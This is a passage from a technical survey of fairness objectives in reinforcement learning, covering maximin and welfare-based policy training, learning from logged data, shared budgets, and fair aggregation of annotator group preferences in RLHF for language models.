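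Siddique and colleagues used Gini welfare to compare three methods: one with no record, one with a record, and one with both a record and random choices. The tasks were protecting two species, gathering three resources and advertising seven products. In the species task, adding the record improved welfare, and adding random choices improved it again and raised the lower of the two returns. The method with both features also had the highest welfare in the resource task, although its returns were less even. These results suggest that both features help in practice, but each result is an average over only five training runs.

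A second paper adds a record to a policy that someone has already trained for total reward. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, leave that policy unchanged and train a separate network to score actions by their effect on fairness. The score shifts the policy's action probabilities while it runs. If R_t is the list of returns received before step t, the network's reward for that step is W(R_{t+1}) − W(R_t). Over an episode of T steps starting at t = 0, the intermediate terms cancel:

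Σ_t [ W(R_{t+1}) − W(R_t) ] = W(R_T) − W(R_0).

The network can therefore learn from step-by-step rewards even though fairness depends on the whole episode. With the plain minimum, these rewards would be sparse. Under the clinic's schedule, the reward would be zero for each of the first nine steps, because C has received nothing yet, and 0.3 for each of the last two. Gini welfare gives earlier feedback because it also puts some weight on the better-off.

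The network's reward measures expected fairness, because the average of the sum above is expected fairness apart from a constant. This does not match the paper's stated aim of maximising the fairness of expected returns. The paper rejects expected fairness on the grounds that it cannot ensure fair treatment, but this objection is weak, since by Jensen's inequality the fairness of expected returns is at least as high as expected fairness.

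Siddique and colleagues tested the method with three standard training algorithms, PPO, A2C and DQN. They compared the original policies with the adjusted ones and with policies trained for Gini welfare from the start. In the species task, the adjusted policies gave the most even results and the highest minimum populations. The table shows the average return of the worst-off objective in the other two tasks, where the objectives are types of crop or resource.

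| Task and algorithm | Original policy | Adjusted policy | Trained for Gini welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four crops, PPO | 0.01 | 0.03 | 52.12 |
| Four crops, A2C | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Four crops, DQN | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Three resources, PPO | 0.03 | 0.22 | 57.05 |
| Three resources, A2C | 0.18 | 0.33 | 2.79 |
| Three resources, DQN | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The adjustment made returns more even overall in both tasks and also raised total reward in the crop task. But it did almost nothing for the worst-off objective, which got less than 1 of a total of several hundred, probably because the adjusted policy stays close to the original, which had learned to ignore that objective. Training for fairness from the start made a large difference with PPO but little or none with the other two algorithms. It also lowered PPO's total in the crop task from 700 to 483. A designer who wants to help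 the worst-off group should therefore not rely on adjusting a finished policy, and should check the lowest return even after training for fairness from the start.

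## Training neural network policies and sharing limited budgets

The three-district clinic problem fits in a small table. A traffic controller that measures the queue in each of 16 lanes would need far too large a table, because even with only ten possible queue lengths per lane, there are 10^16 states. For problems of this size, the policy is usually a neural network, a function with thousands or more adjustable numbers (parameters) that turns a description of the state into a probability for each action.

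Neural network policies make the game between learner and regulator harder to play. The regulator has to estimate the group returns from sampled episodes. The learner's best response is only approximate, because training can stop well short of the best policy, and the designer usually can't tell how far short. The method also outputs a mixture of all the learner's policies, which may mean storing thousands of networks. Averaging their parameters into one network doesn't solve this, because the averaged network can behave unlike any of them.

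The designer could train one more network to imitate the mixture's actions in sampled episodes. Policies that visit a state often would then supply more of the examples from that state, which is the weighting an exact conversion requires. But this takes another round of training and adds another source of error. It would be simpler if the last network the learner trained were itself a maximin policy.

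### Twenty copies for every change of weights

Park and colleagues obtain a single network by searching for the right reward weights. The highest achievable reweighted return is a convex function of these weights, so their algorithm can minimise it by adjusting the weights in small steps. To estimate the slope, it makes 20 copies of its network, assigns each copy slightly different random reward weights, and trains each for one step on its own reweighted reward. It then fits a linear function to the copies' estimated returns, uses the slope of that function to update the reward weights, and discards the copies.

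Another method finds the slope with less computation. If a group's weight rises slightly, the best reweighted return rises by that increase times the group's return. The policy also changes, but it was already the best one, so a small change in it has almost no effect on the reweighted return. The slope is therefore the list of group returns, which one network with an output for each group can estimate.

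Park and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated crossroads where most cars come from the north and south. The reward for each road is minus a measure of its cars' waiting time, so returns closer to zero are better. The worst road's return was −1,455 with their algorithm and −2,397 with a network trained on the average reward of the four roads. The algorithm gave the north and south roads weights of 0.43 and 0.30, and the east and west roads 0.15 and 0.12.

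In the maze with one object of the first type and three of the second, the network trained with the algorithm collected 0.96 and 2.88 of them on average, and the network trained on the average reward collected 0.76 and 2.56. This difference is weak evidence about fairness because the two objectives do not conflict, so the second network collected less only because it was further from finishing its training.

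### Updating the policy and the weights together

Byeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, keep a single policy network and change the weights with a formula. In their game, the learner tries to raise the following quantity and the regulator tries to lower it:

Σ_g λ_g V^g(π) + τ_π H(π) − τ_λ H(λ)

H(π) is the entropy of the policy's choices, summed over the episode, and measures how random they are. H(λ) = −Σ_g λ_g ln λ_g is the entropy of the weights, which is largest when they are all equal. The positive numbers τ_π and τ_λ set how much each entropy counts. These terms reward the learner for acting randomly and the regulator for spreading its weights evenly.

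Each round of the method, called ERAM, begins by running the current policy for a short stretch and estimating every group's return. The learner then improves the policy on the reweighted reward. With few enough states to list, this update has an exact formula:

π_new(a|s) ∝ π(a|s)^κ · exp( (1 − κ) · Q(s,a) / τ_π )

The symbol ∝ means that we rescale the results to sum to 1. Q(s,a) is the expected reweighted return, including the entropy bonus, after taking action a in state s. The number κ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old policy the update keeps. For neural networks, Byeon and colleagues replace the formula with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much the action probabilities can change in one update.

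Finally, the regulator updates the weights:

λ_g,new ∝ ( λ_g · exp(−η V^g) )^β, where β = 1 / (1 + η τ_λ)

The exponential shrinks the weights of groups with high returns, at a speed set by the step size η. The power β, which is below 1, pulls all the weights back towards equality. Suppose the clinic's three weights are equal and the clinic stays in C, giving A, B and C returns of 0, 0 and 3.3. With η = 0.1 and τ_λ = 0.05, one update raises the weights of A and B from 0.33 to 0.37 and lowers C's to 0.26. This regulator changes its weights gradually, so they still depend on earlier rounds, whereas the regulator that kept the clinic alternating between A and B forever moved all its weight at once.

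### What the two entropy terms do

The policy's entropy breaks ties between policies that are equally good for the current weights. Park and colleagues' example with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) shows how. With weights of 1/2 each, the learner's best response chooses each of the first two actions with probability

1 / (2 + exp(−1 / (2τ_π))).

When τ_π = 0.1, the policy takes each of the first two actions with probability 0.498, and each objective gets 1.498 per step, close to the maximum of 1.5. When τ_π = 1, that probability falls to 0.38. The policy then takes the third action in 23 per cent of steps, which lowers the reward for each objective to 1.38 per step.

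In the clinic example, a step in any district is worth the same under the optimal weights of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, so the entropy term would make the learner choose the most random policy. That policy gives each district a third of the time and has a lowest return of 0.37. The regulator therefore has to adjust the weights. If τ_π = 0.01 and there is no entropy term for the weights, they settle at 0.584, 0.258 and 0.158. The learner's only best response is then to draw the districts with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 before each step, which gives every district an expected return of 0.6.

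The entropy of the weights stops the regulator from jumping between groups. Without it, the regulator's best reply is to put all its weight on the worst-off group, and a tiny change in the returns can move that weight to another group. With it, the regulator's best reply is to make each weight proportional to exp(−V^g/τ_λ), which changes smoothly. The learner is then maximising a smoothed version of the minimum,

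−τ_λ ln Σ_g exp(−V^g / τ_λ),

plus its own entropy bonus. For K groups, the smoothed minimum is below the true minimum by at most τ_λ ln K, so apart from the effect of that bonus, smoothing can cost the worst-off group no more than this. With τ_λ = 0.05, the bound for the clinic is 0.055. If we also set τ_π = 0.01, the districts get 0.58, 0.62 and 0.64, so the actual loss is about 0.02.

### Does the last policy converge?

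Byeon and colleagues prove that in problems with few enough states to list, ERAM's latest policy converges, not just the average of its policies. A designer could then deploy the final network and discard the rest. However, the proof needs τ_λ to be at least

12K (R + τ_π ln|A|)² / (τ_π (1 − γ)⁴),

where R is the size of the largest reward, |A| is the number of actions, and γ is the discount factor.

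This is too large to be useful. Since (x + y)² is never less than 4xy, the bound is at least 48KR ln|A| / (1 − γ)⁴, whatever τ_π is. Two groups' returns can differ by at most 2R/(1 − γ). At equilibrium, then, the ratio of any two weights is at most

exp( (1 − γ)³ / (24K ln|A|) ),

which is below 1.031 even with two groups and two actions. The theorem covers only games in which the weights stay within about 3 per cent of each other, so the policy it converges to is close to one that maximises the groups' average reward. Byeon and colleagues also note that the regularised solution is close to the maximin one only when both entropy terms are small, which the theorem's condition rules out.

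Byeon and colleagues tested ERAM on small problems with τ_λ = 0.05, and it converged even though the theorem requires about 31 billion. They generated 50 random problems of each of three sizes, the largest with four states, four actions and four objectives, and measured how much the two players could still gain by changing their choices. This potential gain fell quickly for all three sizes. On problems with two states, ERAM settled near the best value while Park and colleagues' algorithm kept oscillating. The evidence that the last policy is good at useful settings is therefore experimental, with little support from the theorem.

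### Results on traffic signals

A second version, ARAM, pulls the weights towards a reference that it recalculates in every round, instead of towards equal weights. For each objective, it averages the product of that objective's reward and the worst objective's reward. Two roads with long queues at the same time have a large product, so a road that is congested at the same time as the worst road gets a larger reference weight. This would be less useful for the clinic, where no step rewards two districts at once. If the clinic never visited the worst-off district, every product would be 0 and ARAM would be the same as ERAM.

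Byeon and colleagues compared both versions with earlier methods at a simulated crossroads. The objectives are the waiting times on four roads in the scenarios Base-4 and Asym-4, and in 16 lanes in Asym-16. Asym-4 and Asym-16 have less regular traffic. The table shows the return of the worst road or lane, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Base-4 | Asym-4 | Asym-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARAM | −1,160 | −2,696 | −15,043 |
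| ERAM | −1,387 | −2,732 | −17,334 |
| Park and colleagues | −1,681 | −3,510 | −23,663 |
| All weight on the latest worst objective (GGF-PPO) | −1,731 | −3,501 | −21,663 |
| Expected minimum (GGF-DQN) | −1,838 | −3,053 | −17,792 |
| Average reward | −2,774 | −4,245 | −27,499 |

ARAM did best in every scenario, and its worst road or lane did 36 to 58 per cent better than with training on the average reward. The comparison with GGF-PPO is the fairest test of the new weight update, because GGF-PPO uses the same learning algorithm but its regulator has no memory. ERAM beat GGF-PPO by 20 to 22 per cent across the three scenarios.

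ERAM also needs far less memory and time than its predecessor. In the problems with four roads, it used 13,704 parameters per weight update, compared with 274,084 for Park and colleagues' 20 copies. Training took 111 minutes in Base-4 instead of 346, and 356 minutes in Asym-16 instead of 1,125.

The results depend on how we average over training runs. Park and colleagues average each road's return over the runs and then take the minimum. Byeon and colleagues take the minimum in each run first, which is better because a designer deploys one network, not the average of five. If one run gives two roads −1 and −3 and another gives them −3 and −1, the first method gives −2, although each network leaves a road at −3. The 2024 algorithm scores −17,754 in Asym-16 by the first method and −23,663 by the second, so different runs must have neglected different lanes.

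The advantage also depends on tuning. Byeon and colleagues tried 63 combinations of η and β for each version and scenario and reported the best. With ERAM's worst settings in Base-4, the worst road's return was around −6,000, much lower than under training on the average reward. ARAM was much less sensitive to its settings in that scenario.

The differences were smaller in other simulations. In a simulation of two species, an endangered sea otter and the abalone it eats, ARAM scored 31, while ERAM, GGF-PPO and the 2024 algorithm all scored 27. On a robot arm with four targets, all six methods scored between 22 and 25.3. In a maze with two types of object, the worse-served objective scored 1.80 under ARAM, 1.56 under ERAM and 1.47 under GGF-PPO.

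### When the objectives are not groups of people

None of these objectives is a demographic group. A road's return adds up the waiting times of all its cars, so it depends on the number of cars, like the raw sums discussed earlier. If one road carries four times as many cars as another and the controller equalises their total waiting times, drivers on the quiet road wait four times as long on average. A driver may also use several roads in a day, whereas someone in a neglected demographic group may be neglected every time.

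The number of objectives also limits ERAM, which needs an estimated return for every group in every round. This is easy for 16 lanes, but with 2^20 overlapping groups and the 64 hidden units that Byeon and colleagues use, the output layer alone would have 68 million parameters. ERAM has no equivalent of the optimiser that Eaton and colleagues use to find the worst-off group without listing every group. Byeon and colleagues also say that the maximin criterion works best when all objectives have the same units. Group rewards that come from a single scalar reward meet this condition, but separate objectives for otters and abalone do not.

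### Learning from logged data

All of these methods learn by trying out policies, which may be unacceptable when the policies affect patients. Kim and colleagues designed FairDICE to learn from a fixed set of records instead. For each recorded state and action, it estimates how much more or less often the new policy should take that action in that state than the policy that produced the records did. It then trains a network to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those the new policy should take more often.

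A penalty keeps the new policy's occupancy close to that of the data, where the estimates are more reliable. It also prevents the right weights from leading to the wrong policy. Kim and colleagues prove that, with the penalty and the weights FairDICE learns, the reweighted problem has a single solution, which is also the solution to the fairness problem. The penalty therefore serves the same purpose as Park and colleagues' entropy term.

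FairDICE can use a family of fairness measures,

Σ_g (V^g)^(1−q) / (1 − q),

which gives the total for q = 0, Nash welfare in the limit as q approaches 1, and the minimum as q grows without limit. The implied weight of a group is (V^g)^(−q), so a larger q puts more weight on groups with low returns. Kim and colleagues mostly used Nash welfare, and their tests on random problems went up to q = 1.25. In the clinic, the lowest return is 0.37 for q = 1 and 0.41 for q = 1.25. It takes q = 10 to reach 0.58, close to the maximin value of 0.6. These experiments therefore say little about how well FairDICE would work with the maximin objective.

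In one small test, an agent moved through four rooms towards one of three goals, each a separate objective. The data came from 300 episodes of random movement. Maximising total reward gave a total of 0.086 and sent the agent mostly to the nearest goal. Maximising Nash welfare gave a total of 0.082, about 5 per cent less, and made the three returns almost equal.

Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, tried to reproduce these results. They could not match the four-room results at first because the published code and paper left out important details, but they succeeded once Kim and colleagues sent them the original code. They also confirmed the main patterns in the random problems, where a higher q gave more equal returns.

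A coding error invalidated the results on simulated walking and running robots. The program was supposed to multiply the score of each recorded action by that action's own weight. Because two arrays had mismatched shapes, it instead multiplied every score by every weight and added up the results, which gave all the actions the same weight. In these tests, FairDICE therefore only imitated the data, without accounting for fairness. Kim and colleagues confirmed the error, which also explains why they found that the strength of the penalty had little effect.

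After Adema and colleagues corrected the program, most penalty strengths did worse than plain imitation. The best ones usually did about as well as imitation and clearly beat it on one dataset. No single strength worked on every dataset, so a designer would have to compare several by trying out the resulting policies, which learning from records was meant to avoid.

Adema and colleagues added the test with five groups and 100 people that an earlier section described. In this test, later options are more likely to favour groups that have already received more than average, so early inequality tends to grow. FairDICE maximised Nash welfare over 100 objectives, one for each person. When trained on data from a planner that chose at random, it came close to a reference policy that picks the option with the highest Nash welfare among the groups, but it did not when the data came from a planner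 that always favoured the first group.

A milder version of this occurred in the four-room problem, where FairDICE corrected only part of the imbalance when 80 per cent of the recorded visits went to one goal. This is a serious limitation for a method meant to help neglected groups, because the records of a service that neglected a group contain few examples of serving it well. If the clinic's records came from a policy that always stayed in C, FairDICE could never learn to visit A, since it can only change how often the new policy takes actions already in the data.

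### Many people and one budget

In the problems so far, a single system moves from state to state. A health programme instead has many patients whose conditions all change at once, and staff can help only a few each week. If the only choice for each patient is whether to help them, this is a restless bandit problem. "Restless" means that patients' conditions keep changing even when staff do nothing. With 100 patients and three possible conditions each, there are 3^100 combined states.

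A common shortcut is the Whittle index, which gives each patient a priority score that depends only on their own condition. The score is the penalty per intervention at which helping the patient now and waiting would be equally good. Each week the planner helps the patients with the highest scores. To favour a group, the planner can multiply its members' rewards by the group's weight before computing the scores.

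Killian and colleagues' diabetes programme, which has too few monitors, is an example of sharing a limited budget. If each group has a fixed share of the budget, a planner can maximise the lowest group return by repeatedly giving the next unit to whichever group is worst off. Suppose there are four monitors. Without any, tech-savvy patients have a return of 2 and the other group has 1. Each monitor adds 3 to the first group's return or 1 to the second's. Maximising the total gives all four monitors to the first group, for returns of 14 and 1. Helping the worst-off group each time gives the first group one monitor and the second three, for returns of 5 and 4. Compared with maximising the total, this raises the lowest return from 1 to 4 but reduces the total by 40 per cent, from 15 to 9.

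This procedure finds the best fixed split as long as extra units never lower a group's return. But the best policy may need to move resources between groups over time, because a group's fixed share goes unused in any week when nobody in it needs help.

Tu and colleagues study many participants who share a budget at every step, with restless bandits as a special case. They show that some policy maximises both the total and the lowest return if all participants have the same possible states, transition probabilities and rewards, and no one is more likely than another to start in a bad state.

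If a policy maximises the total, shuffling the participants' names at random before each episode keeps the total the same but gives everyone the same expected return, which equals the average. The lowest return can never exceed the average, and no policy has a higher average, so no policy can have a higher lowest return. In the clinic, if a step in every district yielded 0.3, the total would be 3.3 for any timetable, and dividing the time equally would give each district 1.1.

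The planner then needs to know only how many participants are in each state, not which ones. For 100 participants with three possible states each, this reduces 3^100 combinations to 5,151. Tu and colleagues train a network to maximise total reward by choosing how many participants in each state should receive each action. They then pick the individuals at random.

This approach was tested on machines that wear out, with a limit on how many the operator can replace at each step. The table shows results for five machines under two assumptions about costs, scored by Gini welfare with each weight half the previous one.

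| Policy | Exponential costs | Quadratic costs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | 13.77 | 15.91 |
| Network trained on five machines | 12.96 | 15.87 |
| Network trained on two to five machines | 13.28 | 15.86 |
| Whittle index | 12.47 | 15.86 |
| Replace each machine in turn | 11.87 | 14.64 |
| Random | 8.95 | 11.98 |

Under the exact optimum, all machines have the same expected return, so 13.77 and 15.91 are also the highest possible returns for the worst-off machine. Under the other policies, the worst-off machine's return may be lower than the score, because Gini welfare also gives some weight to the better-off machines. Replacing the machines in turn gives them all equal treatment but scores 8 to 14 per cent below the optimum, because the order doesn't depend on which machines are worn out.

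The result does not carry over directly to demographic groups, which usually differ in their needs, their starting points or how much they benefit. The shuffling argument still works among identical people within a group, so treating them alike does not reduce total reward. Any loss comes from differences between the groups. Zhang and Shah found the fair solution more favourable than the one that maximised the total in their experiments on resource allocation. But the loss can be large. It is 45 per cent in the clinic, where a step in C yields three times as much as a step in A.

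## Using the objective when language models learn from human preferences

A language model, the kind of neural network behind a chatbot, usually answers everyone with a single policy. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and an action is the next word or part of a word. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers estimate the reward from people's choices between answers. One group may dislike exactly what another likes, which wasn't a problem in the clinic.

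### One reward from everyone's comparisons

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train the model to imitate good answers. They then ask annotators to choose between pairs of its answers, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. If r(x,y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that

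P(an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x,y₂) − r(x,y₁))).

Finally, an algorithm such as PPO trains the language model to get high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model that imitated good answers.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one long and one short. Group 1 makes up 80 per cent of annotators and chooses the long answer 90 per cent of the time. Group 2 makes up the other 20 per cent and chooses the short answer 90 per cent of the time. The long answer then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model scores it ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05 points, higher. Without the penalty, the best policy is to give the long answer every time, so group 2 never gets the answer it usually chooses.

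*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) attributes this to preferences having more influence the more often they appear in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that pooling labels from unrepresentative contractors implicitly applies a rule for combining preferences, and that this rule may differ from society's.

The hidden rule does not even average the groups' rewards. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer answer A by 4 points and 40 per cent prefer B by 10. The average reward favours B by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6 points. But annotators with a 4-point preference already choose A 98 per cent of the time, so the stronger preference of B's supporters barely affects the comparisons. A wins 59 per cent of them, and the reward model ranks it first. A population in which everyone slightly prefers A would produce the same 59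 per cent, so anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves this in general. It also shows that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, follows the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an answer one point for every answer they rank below it.

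### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, give each group its own reward model and train the language model to maximise the expected score of the lowest-scoring group. They begin with what they call an impossibility result for a single reward. With two groups, the pooled choice probability differs from each group's own by the gap between the groups' probabilities times the other group's share of the data. In the example, the groups' probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, a gap of 0.8, so the pooled probability of 0.74 is 0.16 away from group 1's and 0.64 away from group 2's.

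Chakraborty and colleagues then put a lower bound on a group's alignment gap, which is the reward the group loses compared with what it would get from a model trained for it alone. This bound rises as the group's share η shrinks, whether it is proportional to 1 − η, as in the theorem, or to (1 − η)², as the squared reward mismatch in the proof sketch would imply.

The word "impossibility" is a little strong, because when groups want different answers, any single policy, including the maximin policy, leaves some group with a gap. If each group's disliked answer scores 0, its preferred answer scores ln 9, or about 2.2. A model trained for one group would give that group 2.2, while the maximin policy picks each answer half the time and gives both groups 1.1. The theorem is better read as showing that pooling puts most of the gap on small and unusual groups.

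The method infers the groups from annotators' choices. It starts with one reward model for each assumed group and assigns every annotator to the model that best predicts that annotator's choices. It then retrains each model on its own annotators and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. This is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model with hidden categories. The algorithm then trains the language model in rounds. In each round, it estimates every group's expected score, picks the group with the lowest, and makes one PPO update on that group's reward. *MPO* (2025) confirms that the maximin problem here is again a search over weighted sums of rewards, and proposes combining preferences after training instead.

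In a small test, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for an 80 per cent majority who wanted positive reviews and a minority who wanted short ones. Training with a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. A review can easily be both, so the test involves a neglected preference more than a real conflict between the groups.

The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators. For one pair of groups, a single reward model correctly predicted 67 per cent of one group's choices and 70 per cent of the other's when the groups were equal in size. At a ratio of ten to one, it predicted 72 per cent of the majority's choices and 42 per cent of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the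 original model's. In the last column, the second group in each pair is the minority.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5 and 60.0% | 56.0 and 52.0% | 55.1 and 45.1% |
| P2 | 54.5 and 56.0% | 53.7 and 54.0% | 54.0 and 46.0% |
| P3 | 57.8 and 55.6% | 55.9 and 52.6% | 56.0 and 45.0% |

The second group gains 10 to 15 points over the ten-to-one model, and the first group loses nothing. However, Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning the group rewards from equal numbers of annotators, so the middle column is the closer comparison. The second group gains only 2 to 8 points over that column. With 50 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 7 points. The results are encouraging, but they don't show how well the method works when the minority supplies little data.

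### When the prompt names the group

In MaxMin-RLHF, all groups judge the same answer, so each needs its own reward function, as in Zhang and Shah's model. Eaton and colleagues instead use one reward function and credit its reward to different groups depending on the state. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, show how to convert separate reward functions into a single one of this kind by adding the user's group to the prompt.

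Attaching group g to prompt x gives the state x_g. The same question from two groups is then two different states, so one function r(x_g, y) can represent every group's preferences. The group membership function equals 1 for prompts with g attached and 0 for all others, and the group return is the reward earned on g's prompts. The model cannot change how many prompts each group sends, so the designer can safely divide the group return by that number to get an average reward per prompt.

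This works only if the developer knows the user's group when the model is in use and lets the answer depend on it. If group labels exist only in the training data, the model must still give all groups the same answer. A text that everyone reads, such as a public notice, must also be the same for all groups.

When the prompt identifies the user's group, most of the conflict disappears. The model can give long answers to group 1 and short ones to group 2, so that each gets a reward of 2.2 instead of 1.1. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the maximin problem with the usual penalty then has the same solution as the ordinary problem. In the clinic example, the conflict remains because a step spent in A can't be spent in C. Groups of users also still compete for the network's shared resources, mainly its parameters and training time.

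Ramesh and colleagues' method, GRPO, addresses that competition. The abbreviation more often means group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated training algorithm. Ramesh and colleagues' method trains the policy to minimise the largest group loss, where a group's loss measures how badly the model predicts its members' choices. It gradually gives more weight to groups with high losses, much as ERAM does. A correction for group size keeps groups with little data from losing influence.

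One paper tested a version of the method on Gemma-2B with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using between 309 and 712 data points per country. Averaged over five runs, the method lowered the worst group's loss and raised the lowest group accuracy compared with ordinary training. It put more weight on the two groups that the model already predicted worst. If the groups follow the order the paper lists the countries in, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data, so scarce data is probably not the only reason a group does badly.

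The group with the highest loss is not always the one the model serves worst. If a group's members split 60 to 40 on every question, even a perfect predictor has a loss of 0.67, compared with 0.20 for a group that splits 95 to 5. The method keeps adding weight to the divided group even when predictions for it can't improve. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case objective can be too conservative, and they offer a version that balances worst-case loss against average loss. They also expect little benefit when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

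### Scarce minorities and softer weights

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested MaxMin-RLHF on data with few comparisons from the minority group. The reward model for that group then estimates its preferences poorly, and the language model is trained to maximise this poor estimate. The paper proposes a reward model with a shared layer, trained on every group's choices, and a small separate part for each group.

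In the film review task, a GPT-2 model wrote reviews for a majority who wanted short ones and a minority who wanted positive and fairly short ones. In the other task, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved school mathematics problems for a majority who wanted brief solutions and a minority who wanted step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score. With the true rewards, the maximin policy scored 0.81 on reviews and about 0.41 on mathematics.

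| Minority's share of data | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helps most when the minority is rare. When the minority supplied 15 per cent or more of the mathematics data, separate reward models did better, presumably because the minority then had enough data of its own and sharing pulled its reward towards the majority's. MaxMin-RLHF's mathematics score was lower at 5 per cent than at 1 per cent, which suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs.

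Mukherjee and colleagues also state an error bound that depends on the size of the whole dataset rather than the amount of data from each group. The bound cannot hold for very small groups. If a group has a single annotator, the other annotators' choices may reveal which traits matter to people, but not how much this group cares about each.

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) compares three ways of combining group rewards: the average, the minimum, and weights that adapt to each group's past rewards. Group g's adaptive weight is proportional to exp((1 − h_g)/0.1), where h_g is a running average of the group's past rewards. A group with a running average of 0.7 therefore gets about 2.7 times the weight of a group with 0.8. When the groups' rewards are almost equal, the method switches to a plain average. Each group scores the model's answers itself, so its preference data stays private.

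The models predicted how people would answer survey questions, giving one set of probabilities for all groups. The groups were countries in one dataset and American demographic groups, such as Protestants or people earning over $100,000, in the other. A score of 1 means the predictions match a group's answers perfectly. With adaptive weights, the score for the worst-served country was 0.84 with Gemma-2-2B, 0.83 with Llama-3.2-3B and 0.81 with Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 0.66 to 0.72 before training. Across all tests, adaptive weights raised the worst group's score by up to 28 per cent compared with the average rule.

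They also beat the minimum rule on the worst group's score in most tests, which is surprising because the minimum rule is designed to help that group. This may be partly because the training objective combines the groups' rewards for each answer before averaging over questions. The minimum rule therefore maximises the expected minimum, while the score is the minimum of the groups' averages. One test did show the expected trade-off. When Llama ranked answers to the American questions, the minimum rule gave a slightly higher worst-group score (0.294 against 0.285) and a clearly lower average (0.434 against 0.499). But when the small Qwen model predicted the American answers, the minimum rule had the higher average (0.82 against 0.78). All these scores measure agreement with another model's predictions of what each group thinks, so errors in those predictions affect both training and testing.

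Other recent methods do not maximise the minimum reward across groups. *Procedural Fairness Failures* optimises a separate reward for each type of preference, which narrowed the gaps between groups in a controlled experiment. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) judges each answer relative to the rewards of its own preference group, without reweighting the data. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) addresses the scarcity of labels by collecting more from humans where the model captures preferences poorly or the designer gives them more importance, and uses AI-generated labels for the rest.

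### Groups that exist only in the data

Grouping annotators by their choices finds people with similar tastes, who may have little else in common. If the members of an ethnic minority disagree among themselves, the method spreads them over several clusters, and the maximin objective then protects those clusters rather than the minority as a group.

The developer also has to choose the number of clusters. In Chakraborty and colleagues' test, every annotator was in the right cluster after four rounds, but the test used two clusters for two simulated groups with different preferences. Suppose a cluster of 50 people contains five who want the opposite of the others. With the same 90 per cent preferences as before, the cluster's reward model learns that 82 per cent of choices favour the long answer, and the five are overruled as group 2 was.

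Weak preferences also make the assignment of annotators to groups unreliable. If two equally large groups lean 60 to 40 in opposite directions and each annotator makes 11 comparisons, the method puts about a quarter of the annotators in the wrong group, even with perfect reward models.

### What a small group can demand

The maximin objective does not depend on a group's size. In the example, the model gives the short answer half the time whether group 2 is 20 per cent of users or 0.1 per cent. The objective also favours groups with weak preferences. If group 2 chose the short answer only 55 per cent of the time, that answer would be worth 0.2 points to it, and the model would have to give the short answer 92 per cent of the time to equalise the two groups' rewards. This is Harsanyi's objection about the patient who is hard to treat, applied to a group that is hard to please.

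A more basic problem is that comparisons don't show which group is worse off. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 3 points to all of group 1's scores doesn't change the predicted choices. But group 2 would then always have the lowest score, and the maximin policy would always give the short answer. The outcome therefore depends on a constant that the data cannot determine. A developer can set this constant by measuring each group's gain over the original model, but must justify that choice of baseline. Eaton and colleagues' single reward avoids this problem.

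A group may also want something that no developer should provide, such as abuse of another group. *Position* (2026) argues that alignment should put a non-negotiable floor first, and accepts that this rules out a vast number of preferences that people hold. Rawls similarly put the basic liberties before the difference principle. The developer of a language model would first remove the forbidden answers, then apply the maximin objective to the rest.

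### Quantile fairness

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) propose a target that does not require rewards to be comparable across groups. A policy is q-quantile fair if every group likes the policy at least as much as it likes a share q of all possible policies, measured by volume in the space of occupancies. Adding a constant to a group's rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change how the group ranks policies, so q stays the same.

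In the three-district example, we can describe each timetable by the number of steps it spends in A, B and C. The share of timetables that give A fewer than *a* steps is 1 − (1 − *a*/11)². An equal split gives each district 11/3 steps, which is better for that district than 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9 of all timetables. Any other split gives at least one district fewer steps, so quantile fairness selects the equal split, as Nash welfare does.

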